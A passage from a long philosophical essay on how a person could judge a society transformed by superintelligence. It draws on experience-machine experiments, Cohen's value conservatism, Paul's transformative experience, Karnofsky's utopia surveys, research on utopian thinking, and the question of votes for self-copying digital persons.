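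*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), an essay arguing against Bostrom and Ord, suggests that inborn leanings like this one probably have some lasting adaptive value. They may, but an inherited leaning can also stop being useful. Bostrom and Ord give the example of a sweet tooth, which helped our ancestors when food was scarce and now contributes to diabetes. Our ancestors never had to decide whether to live alongside superintelligence, so a leaning that helped them may not help with that decision.

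### Experiments with the experience machine

Philosophers have tested how people react to an even stranger way of life. In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that would give people any experiences they wanted while they believed everything was real. Most people say they would not plug in, and many philosophers took this as proof that we value contact with reality as well as pleasure. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's question to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven later used a shorter description and found that 71% preferred reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

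Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you. De Brigard gave versions of this choice to 72 American undergraduates in three groups. Among those told nothing about their real life, 54% chose to unplug. Among those told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did. Among those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 (13%) did.

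The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13% as the result for people who imagine they are already in the machine. But those students had an obvious reason to stay, since the alternative was prison. It is better to compare the 54% who would leave the machine for an unspecified reality with the 84% who would refuse to enter it. If people cared only about reality, the two numbers should be about the same. The 30-point gap suggests that many people prefer the life they already have, although Weijers warns that the two samples may have differed in other ways.

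Smith, another critic, objected in 2011 that the samples were small and that De Brigard's story treats relationships differently from Nozick's. His own experiments suggested that this difference could make status quo bias look larger than it is. But he found much the same pattern among a more varied group from two countries. When De Brigard told students that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 59% chose to stay in the machine. In Smith's similar version, 71% did, perhaps because he put more emphasis on having to start again.

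Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking what would be best for a stranger called Boris. In a 2011 experiment, 45 of 93 students (48%) thought that Boris should connect to the machine. When the story added that he had already spent half his life in one, 75 of 124 (60%) thought he should, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In a later version of the half-and-half story, 55% favoured the machine and 45% did not. Weijers concluded that the least biased scenario gives no strong evidence about whether only experiences matter to well-being. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain people's reluctance to plug in.

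These results are a reason to give less weight to the clerk's first reaction, because she might defend the new society just as firmly if she already lived there. But they also cast doubt on the reactions of people who do live there. Even if most of them refused to go back, that would be poor evidence that they were better off.

The experiments also show that people asked to assume a strange technology works don't always do so. In Weijers's study, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine seemed to reject some part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. This counts as a mistake in a thought experiment, but the clerk would not be mistaken to have the same worry, since saying that a real system will work doesn't guarantee that it will.

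### Cohen's defence of existing things

A person who would rather stay with her friends than meet better ones does not seem irrational. G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, thought something similar is true of many valuable things. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when people could replace it with something more valuable. Cohen thought we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for how much value it contains, and also for its connection with us. He also thought people should accept some things as given. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) reports that he found it repugnant to want mastery over everything.

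Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses the Book of Job to illustrate that we can have reason to preserve something we value even if something as good could replace it. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still had reason to want his first children to live, however good the new ones were. Nebel thinks cultures, works of art and institutions can deserve some of the same loyalty.

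If Cohen is right, someone can object to a change in either direction without being biased. The clerk might think a 31-hour week and a 45-hour week would both damage a way of life she values, with its shared lunches and free Friday afternoons. Cohen thought Bostrom and Ord's test did not apply to his view, because they were evaluating consequences and he was not. Nebel replies that an outcome can be better partly because people have preserved what they had reason to preserve. So the test does apply, but Cohen's principle gives the clerk an answer to it. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the benefits of the change could still outweigh her reason for resisting it.

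The double reversal test is harder for her to answer. If she would let the working week fall to 31 hours once the population was younger, she cannot think that the lunches and Friday afternoons matter more than the extra free time. Cohen could reply that by then the machines would have existed for decades and people would have to destroy them to keep the 38-hour week, so there would be existing things to protect on both sides. This reply seems fair, but it is less convincing in the case of the poisoned water, where people would have to damage their own brains to keep things as they were.

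Philosophers disagree about why existing things should have this claim, and their answers have different consequences for a new society. Quigley bases it on people's attachment to what makes up their lives. Losing those things is painful, and someone who never accepts what she has will rarely be content. On his account, the claim fades after the thing has gone. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers the view that preservation can be good for the valuable thing itself, which would be a reason to protect an ancient forest even if nobody cared about it. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as a value. A planner who accepted this would count an old town's historical significance but might still decide to demolish the town.

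On any of these accounts, Cohen's argument gives the clerk a reason to keep particular valuable things, such as a craft, a language or the town council on which her father served, but not cancer or poverty. The designers of a new society could answer much of the objection by leaving valuable things alone and adding to them. That would be harder if the new society depended on replacing human government, which some people value partly because it is theirs.

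Cohen conceded that, for particular valuable things, his principle favours keeping a new thing over restoring the older one it replaced, and he regarded this as a shortcoming. People born into a post-superintelligence society could therefore use his argument to defend that society.

### Choosing what nobody has experienced

Even if the clerk is neither biased nor attached to her present life, she may be unable to judge the new one. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach someone what she could not have known beforehand and also change what she wants. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*.

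Paul thinks that such experiences are a problem for the usual account of rational choice. Villiger (2024) explains in *Transformative Experience* that, on this account, a person should weight the value of each outcome by its probability, as in the clerk's choice between a local reform and a distant society, and take the option with the highest total. Part of the value of having a child depends on what it is like, and Paul thinks that people can find this out only by imagining it from the inside. Someone who has never had that kind of experience cannot imagine it accurately, so she has no value to give that outcome and cannot complete the calculation.

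Political changes can transform people too. Allen (2017), in *Choosing uncertainty*, applies Paul's idea to politics and says that some decisions are collectively transformative. Meena Krishnamurthy works through an example in *Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?* People who have always lived under an autocracy do not know what it is like to live in a democracy. If Paul is right, they cannot know whether they will value it, so they cannot rationally choose it.

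Krishnamurthy does not accept this conclusion. She points out that people in an autocracy may have made decisions democratically with their families or neighbours, and so have a rough idea of what democracy is like. They may also owe democracy to one another, whatever it feels like to live in one, because it protects human rights. And they can learn from countries that began in a similar position and have already become democracies.

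Other critics of Paul say that transformative choices are merely very uncertain ones. On this view, the clerk can assign the new life an even chance of being worth 80 or 10, and compare its expected value of 45 with the 60 she assigns to her current life. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, adds that experiences we can know nothing about in advance are very rare. People who have eaten green and red grapes can make a sensible guess about a yellow one. Paul's defenders can still ask how the clerk arrived at 80 and 10. She can judge a new fruit by other fruit, but there may be no society similar enough to one with superintelligence for her to judge it by.

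The most practical answer is to ask people who have had the experience. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe what they see. Looking is rational because all the reports are good. Paul objects that a person who relies on other people's reports is not choosing authentically, from her own point of view. Losing that authenticity seems a small sacrifice for avoiding a disaster. Villiger describes a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

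Testimony has a more serious weakness when the people giving it differ from the person asking. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of all women describe childbirth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural cannot assume that her own chance is 50%. For societies, Krishnamurthy proposes looking at countries with a similar culture, economy and starting point.

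No country has lived under a post-superintelligence order, so the clerk has no reports to average and no groups to compare herself with. Mathony and Messerli's result does not replace those reports, because researchers can check a prediction only after someone has had the experience. The clerk can still ask retired people about life without a job, or remember how it felt when software rejected her loan application. But retired people live among people who work, and she could complain to a human manager about the loan. Each experience resembles only one part of life in the new society, and happened in surroundings that the new society would change.

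Some of the other replies do not need witnesses. The clerk could reasonably choose almost any alternative if her present life were terrible. Rachel McKinnon makes this argument about gender transition, which can be rational for someone whose life would be unbearable without it. A person dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure could make the same argument, but it would not justify imposing the change on everyone else. Krishnamurthy says that moral reasons also remain available. They can show that the clerk ought to accept something, whether or not she will like it.

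Paul's own solution is that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. Villiger reports that few philosophers accept this. If the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh every other consideration, as Paul suggests, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. Curiosity also doesn't help someone choose between two new experiences, and the clerk faces several proposals for societies that nobody has tried. Discovery is also a poor reason for a collective decision, because a person who may risk her own life to discover something may not impose that risk on everyone else.

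### Approval that the new order produces

Suppose people enter the new society and, after ten years, nearly all of them say they are glad. Living there has changed what they want, so their approval may not vindicate the society, even though its supporters would think it does. The same people might have been equally glad about a worse society that had changed them differently.

The clerk might therefore insist that only her present judgement counts. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will change him. He doesn't want his later, richer self to overrule him, so he tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. But if everyone had this attitude to change, people could never learn that their ideals were mistaken, and Franklin's generation would have had a permanent veto over ours.

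The opposite rule, that only the later judgement counts, has worse results because it would justify any society that was good enough at making people like it. That includes the society in *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition children before birth and give adults a drug when they feel unhappy.

Richard Pettigrew proposes counting both. In his theory, a person making a choice gives some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. Take a simplified case in which the clerk now rates her present society at 60 and the new one at 30. If she moves, she will come to rate the new one at 80. If she stays, her opinion won't change. Let *w* be the weight she gives to her later self. Moving is then worth

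30(1 − *w*) + 80*w* = 30 + 50*w*,

which is more than 60 only if *w* is greater than 0.6. Now suppose that the designers add a programme that makes people more contented, so that her later rating rises to 100. Moving is then worth 30 + 70*w*, and *w* only has to exceed about 0.43. The designers have made the move easier to justify without improving anything except her opinion of it.

Paul instead objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people whose preferences have to be combined in a vote, and that he assumes the selves' ratings are on a common scale. An 80 from someone who has forgotten what it was like to have a profession might not mean the same as an 80 from someone who has one. R. A. Briggs would count the preferences a person actually has over her life, without favouring the present ones, and ignore those she would have had if she had chosen differently. This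 does not remove the difficulty either, because the preferences she will actually have depend on which society she chooses.

A better approach is to ask how people came to approve. Some changes of mind come from learning. A man who opposed votes for women might have changed his mind after women began voting and none of his predictions came true, and he could have explained this in terms his earlier self would have understood. Other changes come from having no alternative, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Others come from indoctrination, which was Simmons's reason for not measuring legitimacy by belief.

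Approval means more when it comes from people who remember the old society, can hear from its defenders, and could go back if they wanted to. Migrants between countries are often in this position. But only the first generation to live under a new order would remember what came before. Their children would have no earlier judgement to compare with their current one, and they could not visit the old society if it no longer existed.

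Gradual change does not solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people can fall in love through a series of small steps, none of them transformative, and end up with a life they could not have imagined at the beginning. Such steps can lead a person into a good marriage or a controlling relationship. In either case, she may have agreed to every step and may say afterwards that she is happy.

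The clerk's present judgement is less informed than the one she would make after ten years in the new society, and it may be heavily biased toward the status quo. But the new society has not shaped it, and if the move is irreversible, her later judgement would come too late to act on.

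## How people respond to descriptions of ideal societies

Researchers can learn what people currently think of an unfamiliar society by describing it and asking them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked for social scientists who had done this. The only relevant field he could find was a branch of literary criticism, and much of the discussion at its annual conference was about dystopias. He took the results of his own survey there and had the impression that people found the idea of polling the public about utopia rather silly.

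### Karnofsky's survey

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports asking several hundred people online to rate descriptions of ideal societies on a 5-point scale. Some came from utopian literature, and he wrote the others himself. None averaged as high as 4. Another part of the survey asked about single properties of a society, and these scored much higher. He lists three that scored 4.5 or more: "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender".

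These scores fit Popper's view that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals, since all three properties are absences of something bad. But respondents scored the properties without any mention of what achieving them would require. People who want nobody to go hungry may still disagree about whether to tax the rich to feed the poor. A proposal for a post-superintelligence order has to include the means as well as the ends, so its supporters can't assume it would be as popular as its goals.

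Whole societies may also score lower because a longer description contains more to dislike. Suppose each detail suits 90% of readers, and disliking one detail doesn't affect whether a reader dislikes another. Then every detail will suit 59% of readers if there are five details, but only 35% if there are ten. Karnofsky drew a similar lesson in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018), saying that people agree on some basic things but that it is hard to describe a whole society without offending someone.

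Letting people choose how to live did not always make a described society more appealing. Karnofsky showed each respondent one of three statements at random: that people have many lovers, that they are faithful to one, or that they can choose. None scored well. If respondents objected only to being told how to live, the statement that people can choose should have been popular. Perhaps some also care how their neighbours live, which would be a problem for any proposal that relies on letting people choose, such as Nozick's meta-utopia.

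Among the full descriptions, though, the one that emphasised freedom did best. Karnofsky had expected people to prefer societies that matched their politics, so he wrote one for libertarians, some for conservatives, and one in which a wise and just government took care of everyone. His respondents were so left-wing that he thought Hillary Clinton would have won an election among them by 50 or 60 points. They still rated the libertarian society highest and the government one lowest.

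In the winning description, people can do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy or sell anything and choose how their children are educated. Technology has also made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they want, and everyone is happy and has close friends, so respondents may have liked the wealth more than the freedom. A shorter version that left out the happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, so freedom probably had some appeal. Even that version implies abundance, though, because people who can do whatever they want are presumably not short of money. The other descriptions in the top five also emphasised abundance.

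A survey could separate the appeal of freedom from the appeal of abundance by describing a free society and an unfree one, each in a rich and a poor version, and comparing the four scores. The difference matters because freedom and abundance need different defences. A constitution can guarantee certain freedoms, but abundance is a forecast, and even if it came true, people would disagree about who should own the wealth.

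The winning description averaged below 4 even though it stated that everyone was happy. Some respondents may not have believed it, like the students who worried that Nozick's experience machine would break down.

### Why descriptions put people off

Karnofsky thinks descriptions of ideal societies tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict, although people get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties and often become friends by facing them together. He points out that even jokes often make fun of somebody. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of living, and readers imagine everybody living in those ways. They sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they could not list, so any invented world seems to have something missing.

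One of Karnofsky's examples is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky accepts that each detail would be an improvement for most people, but when he pictures them together, he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain. He is put off further by the communal child-rearing, the taboo on saying thank you, and the counsellors who supervise people's behaviour. He finds the result almost identical to *Brave New World*, which Huxley meant as a warning.

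Some of these negative reactions may be due to the descriptions rather than the societies. A one-page account of life in Winnipeg might also sound dull and homogeneous, because it would leave out most of the arguments, jokes and ways people live there. A survey could test this by describing a real country in the same style without naming it. If present-day Denmark also averaged less than 4, the low scores would be poor evidence against ideal societies. But a reader who dislikes the communal child-rearing in Skinner's book is objecting to the society itself, since communal child-rearing is part of its design.

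Karnofsky thinks concrete descriptions of a good future put people off. Abstract ones, which promise freedom and leave the details open, avoid this, but he thinks they are too hard to picture to be very compelling. His survey supports the first claim better than the second, because the abstract description was the most popular and its rating doesn't show whether people found it inspiring.

Abstract descriptions can also hide disagreement, which is a problem for public justification. A clerk might approve of a free and wealthy society because she imagines long lunches with her friends, while her brother approves because he imagines paying no taxes. Public justification allows people to accept the same arrangement for different reasons, but these two would have accepted different arrangements, and they might stop agreeing as soon as somebody filled in the details.

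### From today without cancer to permanent pleasure

Karnofsky responds to the dilemma by describing a range of societies. The most conservative is a world exactly like ours, except that cancer does not exist. Readers can then remove whatever else they think is plainly bad, such as hunger, violence or racism. In the most radical, everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time. They might be in a stupor, or reliving one happy moment forever without remembering having lived it before.

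In a world closer to the conservative end, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and many people make art, games and scientific discoveries far more ambitious than ours. One "song" is a simulation in which the listener lives through the first fifty years of someone's life, including a long marriage that finally fails, and then walks into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right music. People in this world still have careers and property, and they still fail and envy one another. In a slightly more radical version, meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone calmer and less jealous. Karnofsky thinks this change already makes the world sound a bit more dull and alien.

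He does not expect any one of these worlds to satisfy most readers, but he hopes that each reader can find a point on the spectrum that would satisfy her. But the clerk and her brother might choose different points, and there might be no society that both would accept.

Even a conservative ideal, such as today's world without disease, involves more change than it seems to. If nobody got cancer, more people would live long enough to draw pensions, and hospitals would need different staff. A superintelligence that could cure cancer could probably also do a clerk's job, so keeping everything else the same would require strict limits on its use. Supporters who describe a post-superintelligence society as today's world without disease are describing only its most popular part.

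Some evidence suggests that people want an ideal society to have less than the maximum amount of good qualities such as friendliness, freedom, creativity and technological progress. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, by Kashima and Fernando, reviews two studies by Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, covering 9 and 27 countries. Participants rated how much of each quality an ideal society would have, from 0 (none) to 100 (absolute). Overall scores ranged from about 61 in South Korea to about 84 in Mexico, although some of the variation between countries may come from how readily people use the top of a scale.

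### What imagining a better society does to people

Karnofsky's respondents read about societies that someone else had designed. Psychologists have also studied what happens when people imagine their own. The sociologist Ruth Levitas had argued that a utopia can help people criticise or change their society, but can also console them for its faults, so that they daydream instead of acting.

In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas with three studies. They developed a questionnaire about how much people think about ideal societies and used it with one British and two American samples. According to Kashima and Fernando's review, people with high scores were less satisfied with their society, less motivated to defend it and more willing to act to change it. They were also more prone to escapism. These are only correlations, and dissatisfied people may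 be more likely to start imagining something better.

The experiments give better evidence about cause and effect. Fernando and his co-authors asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to write about their "ideal or best possible society". Compared with a control group, these participants were less satisfied with their current society and more willing to help change it, but no more escapist.

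In one experiment, some participants imagined an ideal society and then contrasted the present one with it, while others thought about the present first. Those who began with the ideal were more inclined to engage with their society than those who began with the present, but no more so than people who thought only about the ideal. Fernando and colleagues concluded that imagining a utopia motivates people because they contrast the present with it. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since adding the contrast made no difference, although people may make the comparison without being told to. Kashima and Fernando say the idea needs further testing.

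It is also unclear how often these intentions lead to action. *What could be?*, a later study of different types of utopian vision, cites work by Bird and colleagues, who found that imagining an ideal society made supporters of climate justice less exhausted but had no effect on their collective action.

People have reason to be wary when imagining an ideal society motivates them to want change. Writing about such a society makes people less satisfied with their own, but it gives them no new information about whether the ideal one would work. A company that invited the public to imagine life after superintelligence might make people more willing to accept the change without giving them any reason to expect it to go well.

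People do not seem hostile to utopian thinking in general. *Utopianism and Politics* (Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) combined seven surveys of 1,413 Americans and Australians from 2015 to 2023. On a 7-point scale, the average score for thinking about ideal societies and approving of such thinking was between 4.1 and 4.8 in every survey, while the average for regarding it as dangerous was between 2.5 and 3.8. Utopian thinking was slightly more common on the far left and far right than in the centre in the United States, and more common on the left in Australia. These differences were small, and politics, age, gender and survey date together explained only 5% of the variation in the United States and 9% in Australia.

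The samples were not representative, but they suggest a different explanation for Karnofsky's low scores. People may be willing to imagine an ideal society and still dislike the ones others design for them.

### Which societies people want

Fernando and O'Brien led studies, also reviewed by Kashima and Fernando, that compared two ready-made visions of society. Everyone has access to material wealth in the "Sci-Fi" society, while the "Green" society has just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty. American participants rated the Green society as warmer, freer, fairer and more democratic.

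This makes it less likely that abundance alone explains Karnofsky's survey results. Nobody in the Green society is rich, but nobody is poor either, and people may care more about avoiding poverty than about being wealthy. The ratings don't settle this, because someone can think a society is warm and fair and still prefer to live in a richer one.

Participants who liked the Green society were more motivated to change their own society and more likely to donate to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. Liking the Sci-Fi society was associated with neither. The donation result is unsurprising, since people who want a greener world are likely to favour an environmental charity. The lack of association between liking the Sci-Fi society and general motivation for change is more interesting. In a further experiment, the Green vision led people to pursue environmental goals more than the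 Sci-Fi vision did, apparently because it made them think ordinary people could help bring it about.

A post-superintelligence society is closer to the Sci-Fi vision. The clerk can plant trees or eat less meat, but she cannot help build a superintelligence, so she may see the new society as something specialists are doing to her. She may also expect it to be less warm than today's society. Kashima and Fernando report that people in different cultures expect future society to be more competent but less warm and benevolent.

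People's visions of an ideal society vary within countries as well as between them. In *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022) studied samples from Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most people's visions fitted one of four types, which they called Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. The four countries shared these types, but some types were more common in one country than in another.

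Fernando and colleagues suggest that these shared visions could give people in different countries common ground. That seems plausible for two Futurists in Shanghai and Leeds, but a Futurist and a Primitivist who both live in Leeds still want incompatible societies. Superintelligence clearly fits a Futurist society, and a Modern Green society might use it to develop clean energy, but Primitivists would probably not want it at all. Finding the Futurist vision in several countries therefore doesn't show that it could unite the people of any one country.

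### Appeal and justification

All these studies measure what appeals to people, but a society can be appealing without being justified. Suppose that 90 out of 100 respondents give a society 5 points and the other ten give it 1. The average is 4.6, about the same as for a world without hunger. But if the ten gave it 1 because they would not be allowed to vote, the society fails the test of public justification. Respondents may not know that such a group exists. A one-page summary of More's *Utopia*, for example, could easily leave out the slaves.

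An arrangement can also be justified without being appealing. In 1959, about two-thirds of the men who voted in a Swiss referendum refused to give women the vote in federal elections. Their dislike of the proposal did not make it unjust. Likewise, hardly anyone enjoys food rationing, but in a shortage it may be the only fair way to share the food.

Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he was trying to understand how people think, not to take a vote. For that purpose, people's reasons would be more useful than their scores. The clerk might give a society 2 points because it sounds boring, or because the community would take over raising her children. The designers could address the first complaint with a livelier description, but the second is an objection to the society itself. They would have to show her why it should not count against their proposal, or change the proposal.

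## Arguments from moral principles and from goods people already know

Designers who want to answer the clerk's objections need reasons she could accept, and they can't draw those reasons from any earlier society. Two kinds of argument are meant to work without such a precedent. The first starts from moral principles that hold whatever the facts are. The second is that a future society could contain far more of the best parts of the lives people already lead.

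### Cohen on facts and principles

G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things, also thought that moral principles which depend on facts rest on deeper principles that do not. *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics* (Rossi, 2015) gives Cohen's example. Someone thinks that people should keep their promises because those who rely on the promises can pursue their projects only if the promises are kept. This fact supports her principle only if she also thinks that people should help one another pursue their projects. If she stopped believing the fact, she might give up the principle about promises, but she would still have whatever reason she had for the principle about helping.

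She may hold *P₁* because of another fact, such as that people can be happy only if they pursue their projects. In that case she also needs another principle, that people should help one another to be happy. Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, sets out the general argument:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation is a further principle that does not depend on that fact.
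3. The chain of explanations ends somewhere, because nobody has infinitely many reasons.
4. So anyone who bases a principle on a fact also holds some principle that depends on no fact at all.

Johannsen thinks Cohen said too little in defence of the first two steps, and he borrows a better defence from the philosopher David Miller. On this defence, a statement of fact never implies by itself that anyone ought to do anything, so an argument for a principle always needs another premise about what matters. Cohen accepted that people have to engage with the facts to arrive at their principles, as Crooked Timber's *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003) notes, but he was not describing that process.

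Nielsen (2012), in *Rescuing Political Theory From Fact-Insensitivity*, rejects the conclusion. He thinks moral principles and factual beliefs support one another in a web, and the most fundamental principles are just the ones most deeply embedded in it. The clerk can leave this dispute unsettled because she only needs principles that would survive the arrival of superintelligence, and Nielsen's view allows that some of the deeply embedded ones would.

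Cohen's idea is useful when technology changes something that everyone had treated as fixed. Johannsen's example is natural ability. Philosophers who care about equality have generally assumed that governments cannot redistribute talent. Cohen thought unequal talent was unfair in itself, while Ronald Dworkin and Kok-Chor Tan thought it was unfair only when it affected people's access to things like income. As long as nobody can alter talent, both sides can support the same taxes. If genetic technology could raise people's abilities, Cohen's view would give a reason to raise those of the least talented first, while Dworkin and Tan's view might not. This obscure disagreement would then matter in practice, and people could work out which view they held before the technology arrived.

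### Equal votes for people who can make copies of themselves

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, apply Cohen's idea to a change in what persons are like. They start from Rawls's view that to count as a person in politics, someone must have a sense of justice, so that she can cooperate on fair terms, and must be able to form and pursue her own idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could have both capacities without being able to feel anything. They do not think current systems have them, but they think developers may soon be able to build ones that do.

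Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also reject giving artificial persons exactly the rights that humans have. An artificial person might split into many identical duplicates, merge them again, restore itself from a saved copy and live indefinitely. It might not need other people's cooperation in the way that humans do. They conclude that familiar principles of justice may stop applying, but that the deeper convictions about fairness, equality and freedom remain and may support new principles. They leave open how many votes an entity that can duplicate itself should have.

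A hypothetical case shows how much the deeper convictions help to answer the question. A district has 900 human voters and 100 digital ones. The day before an election, one of the digital voters makes 1,000 copies of itself.

| Voting rule | Votes held by the copier and its copies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each running copy | 1,001 of 2,000 | 50.05% |
| One vote for an original and all its copies together | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
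| One vote for each copy after 18 years | 1 of 1,000 at this election | 0.1% |
| Separate human and digital chambers, with one vote for each copy | 1,001 of 1,100 in the digital chamber | 91% of that chamber |

Following Cohen, the clerk can ask why she believes in one person, one vote. She might give two reasons: everyone who has to obey the law should have an equal say in it, and nobody should be able to increase their own say at will. Among humans the rule satisfies both, because a voter cannot become two voters. Parents do raise new voters, but this takes about 18 years, and the children often vote differently from their parents.

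These two reasons conflict when a voter can copy itself. If every copy is a person who has to obey the law, the clerk's belief in an equal say supports giving the copier and its 1,000 copies one vote each, but her belief that nobody should be able to multiply their own say supports giving them one vote in total.

Her reasons still imply that the district may not exclude digital persons just because they run on computers, let the company that owns the computers vote on their behalf, or let anyone buy extra influence by paying for more copies. These conclusions don't depend on a forecast of how a mixed society would work.

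But she cannot tell from her reasons which rule to adopt. A single vote for the whole group looks fair the day after the copying, but fifty years later, when the copies have different jobs, friends and politics, it looks like giving one vote to all of one great-grandmother's descendants. An 18-year wait only postpones the copier's majority, and it denies the vote to copies who are already as mature as the original. Separate chambers would protect the humans from the copier but would not protect the other 99 digital voters. The district could instead restrict copying, and one vote each would then work much as it does now, but few people would accept a similar restriction on having children.

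Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, point out that if digital beings get full voting rights and their population grows faster than the human population, they will soon hold most of the votes. On moral views that give human values special importance, this could mean losing almost everything worthwhile. Giving digital beings too few rights could be just as serious a mistake.

### Why principles do not choose institutions

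Rossi accepts that some moral principles do not depend on facts, but argues that people cannot use them to judge which institutions are more just. Cohen distinguished ultimate principles from "rules of regulation", which people adopt in light of the facts, as a district would adopt a voting rule. He also admitted that ultimate principles conflict and that he had no method for combining them. Rossi infers that anyone choosing between rules has to rely on intuitions about particular cases, and he asks what purpose the ultimate principles then serve.

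One example is Britain's Council Tax, a tax on homes that rises in steps. Cohen thought it was inconsistent with the principle that "the broadest backs should bear the greatest burdens". According to Rossi, Cohen defended this view with more intuitions about hypothetical taxpayers rather than deducing it from the principle.

The voting case partly supports Rossi. The clerk's two reasons give her no way to weigh one against the other, so she cannot use them to rank the four rules in the table. But they did exclude several arrangements, which is more than Rossi's question suggests. He also thinks that theories which take account of facts are better for choosing institutions. That may be true of taxes on homes, but here nobody knows the relevant facts, such as whether copies would keep voting alike or whether digital persons would tolerate a human veto. Gaus's neighbourhood constraint therefore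 applies to the choice of a voting rule, even if it does not apply to the principles behind that rule.

More troublingly, the clerk may be wrong about her own principles. Hall (2013), in *Political realism and fact-sensitivity*, argues that the political principles people are willing to endorse depend on factual judgements about how those principles apply. The clerk might say that everyone who has to obey the law should have an equal say, then take it back when she learns that this would give a single copier control of the district. A defender of Cohen can reply that she has discovered a more complicated principle that she held all along. This reply preserves Cohen's thesis, but it means that she cannot be sure what her deepest principles are until she has seen what they lead to. Thought experiments can show her some of this, though precedents would ordinarily show her much more.

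### Extrapolating from the best moments

The other argument begins with experience. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes as one of the reader's possible future selves. He asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps in love, in a flash of understanding or in prayer, and describes how quickly it fades into ordinary life. Life in utopia, he says, is as far beyond that moment as the sun is beyond the word "sun" in yellow ink. To reach it, people would have to defeat ageing and disease, expand their minds, and replace the sources of suffering in their brains with sources of well-being.

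The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in a similar way in his essay "Actually Possible". He thinks that the best experiences people have had come close to proving what life can be like, and that people can follow the same direction much further. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Some moments of health, love or understanding are far better than ordinary life.
2. What makes them better depends on the condition of people's brains, bodies and relationships.
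3. Technology could improve these conditions far beyond their present limits and make the improvement last.
4. More of these goods would make life better.
5. So a life far better than anyone has yet had is possible.

Carlsmith supports the third step by noting that small changes in brain chemistry already greatly affect how people feel, and that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, far from a physical limit. These facts make it plausible that much better experiences are possible, but they do not show that anyone could produce them safely.

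The argument avoids a problem Karnofsky found with descriptions of ideal societies. Readers do not have to like a stranger's idea of a good life, because they supply the example themselves. The argument also partly answers Paul's worry that people cannot value an experience they have never had. The clerk has been in love and in good health, so she has some idea of what more of both would be like.

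However, the conclusion is only that a much better life is possible. Bostrom offers no blueprint or timetable in his letter, and he denies that utopia is a form of social organisation. A dictatorship with good doctors might provide many of the same experiences as a democracy. The argument therefore gives the clerk a reason to care about what superintelligence could do, but no reason to accept one post-superintelligence order over another.

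### Effort, scarcity and being needed

The fourth step is the most doubtful, because some goods may depend on conditions that superintelligence would remove. Bostrom takes up this problem in a later book, *Deep Utopia*. He imagines that people develop superintelligence safely, use it well, and end up in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He asks what would then give life a point.

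Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two levels of the problem. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure, with education for hobbies, art, sport and conversation. In "deep redundancy", hobbies lose their practical point too. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and an AI system could edit new skills into their brains, so nobody would need to exercise or study.

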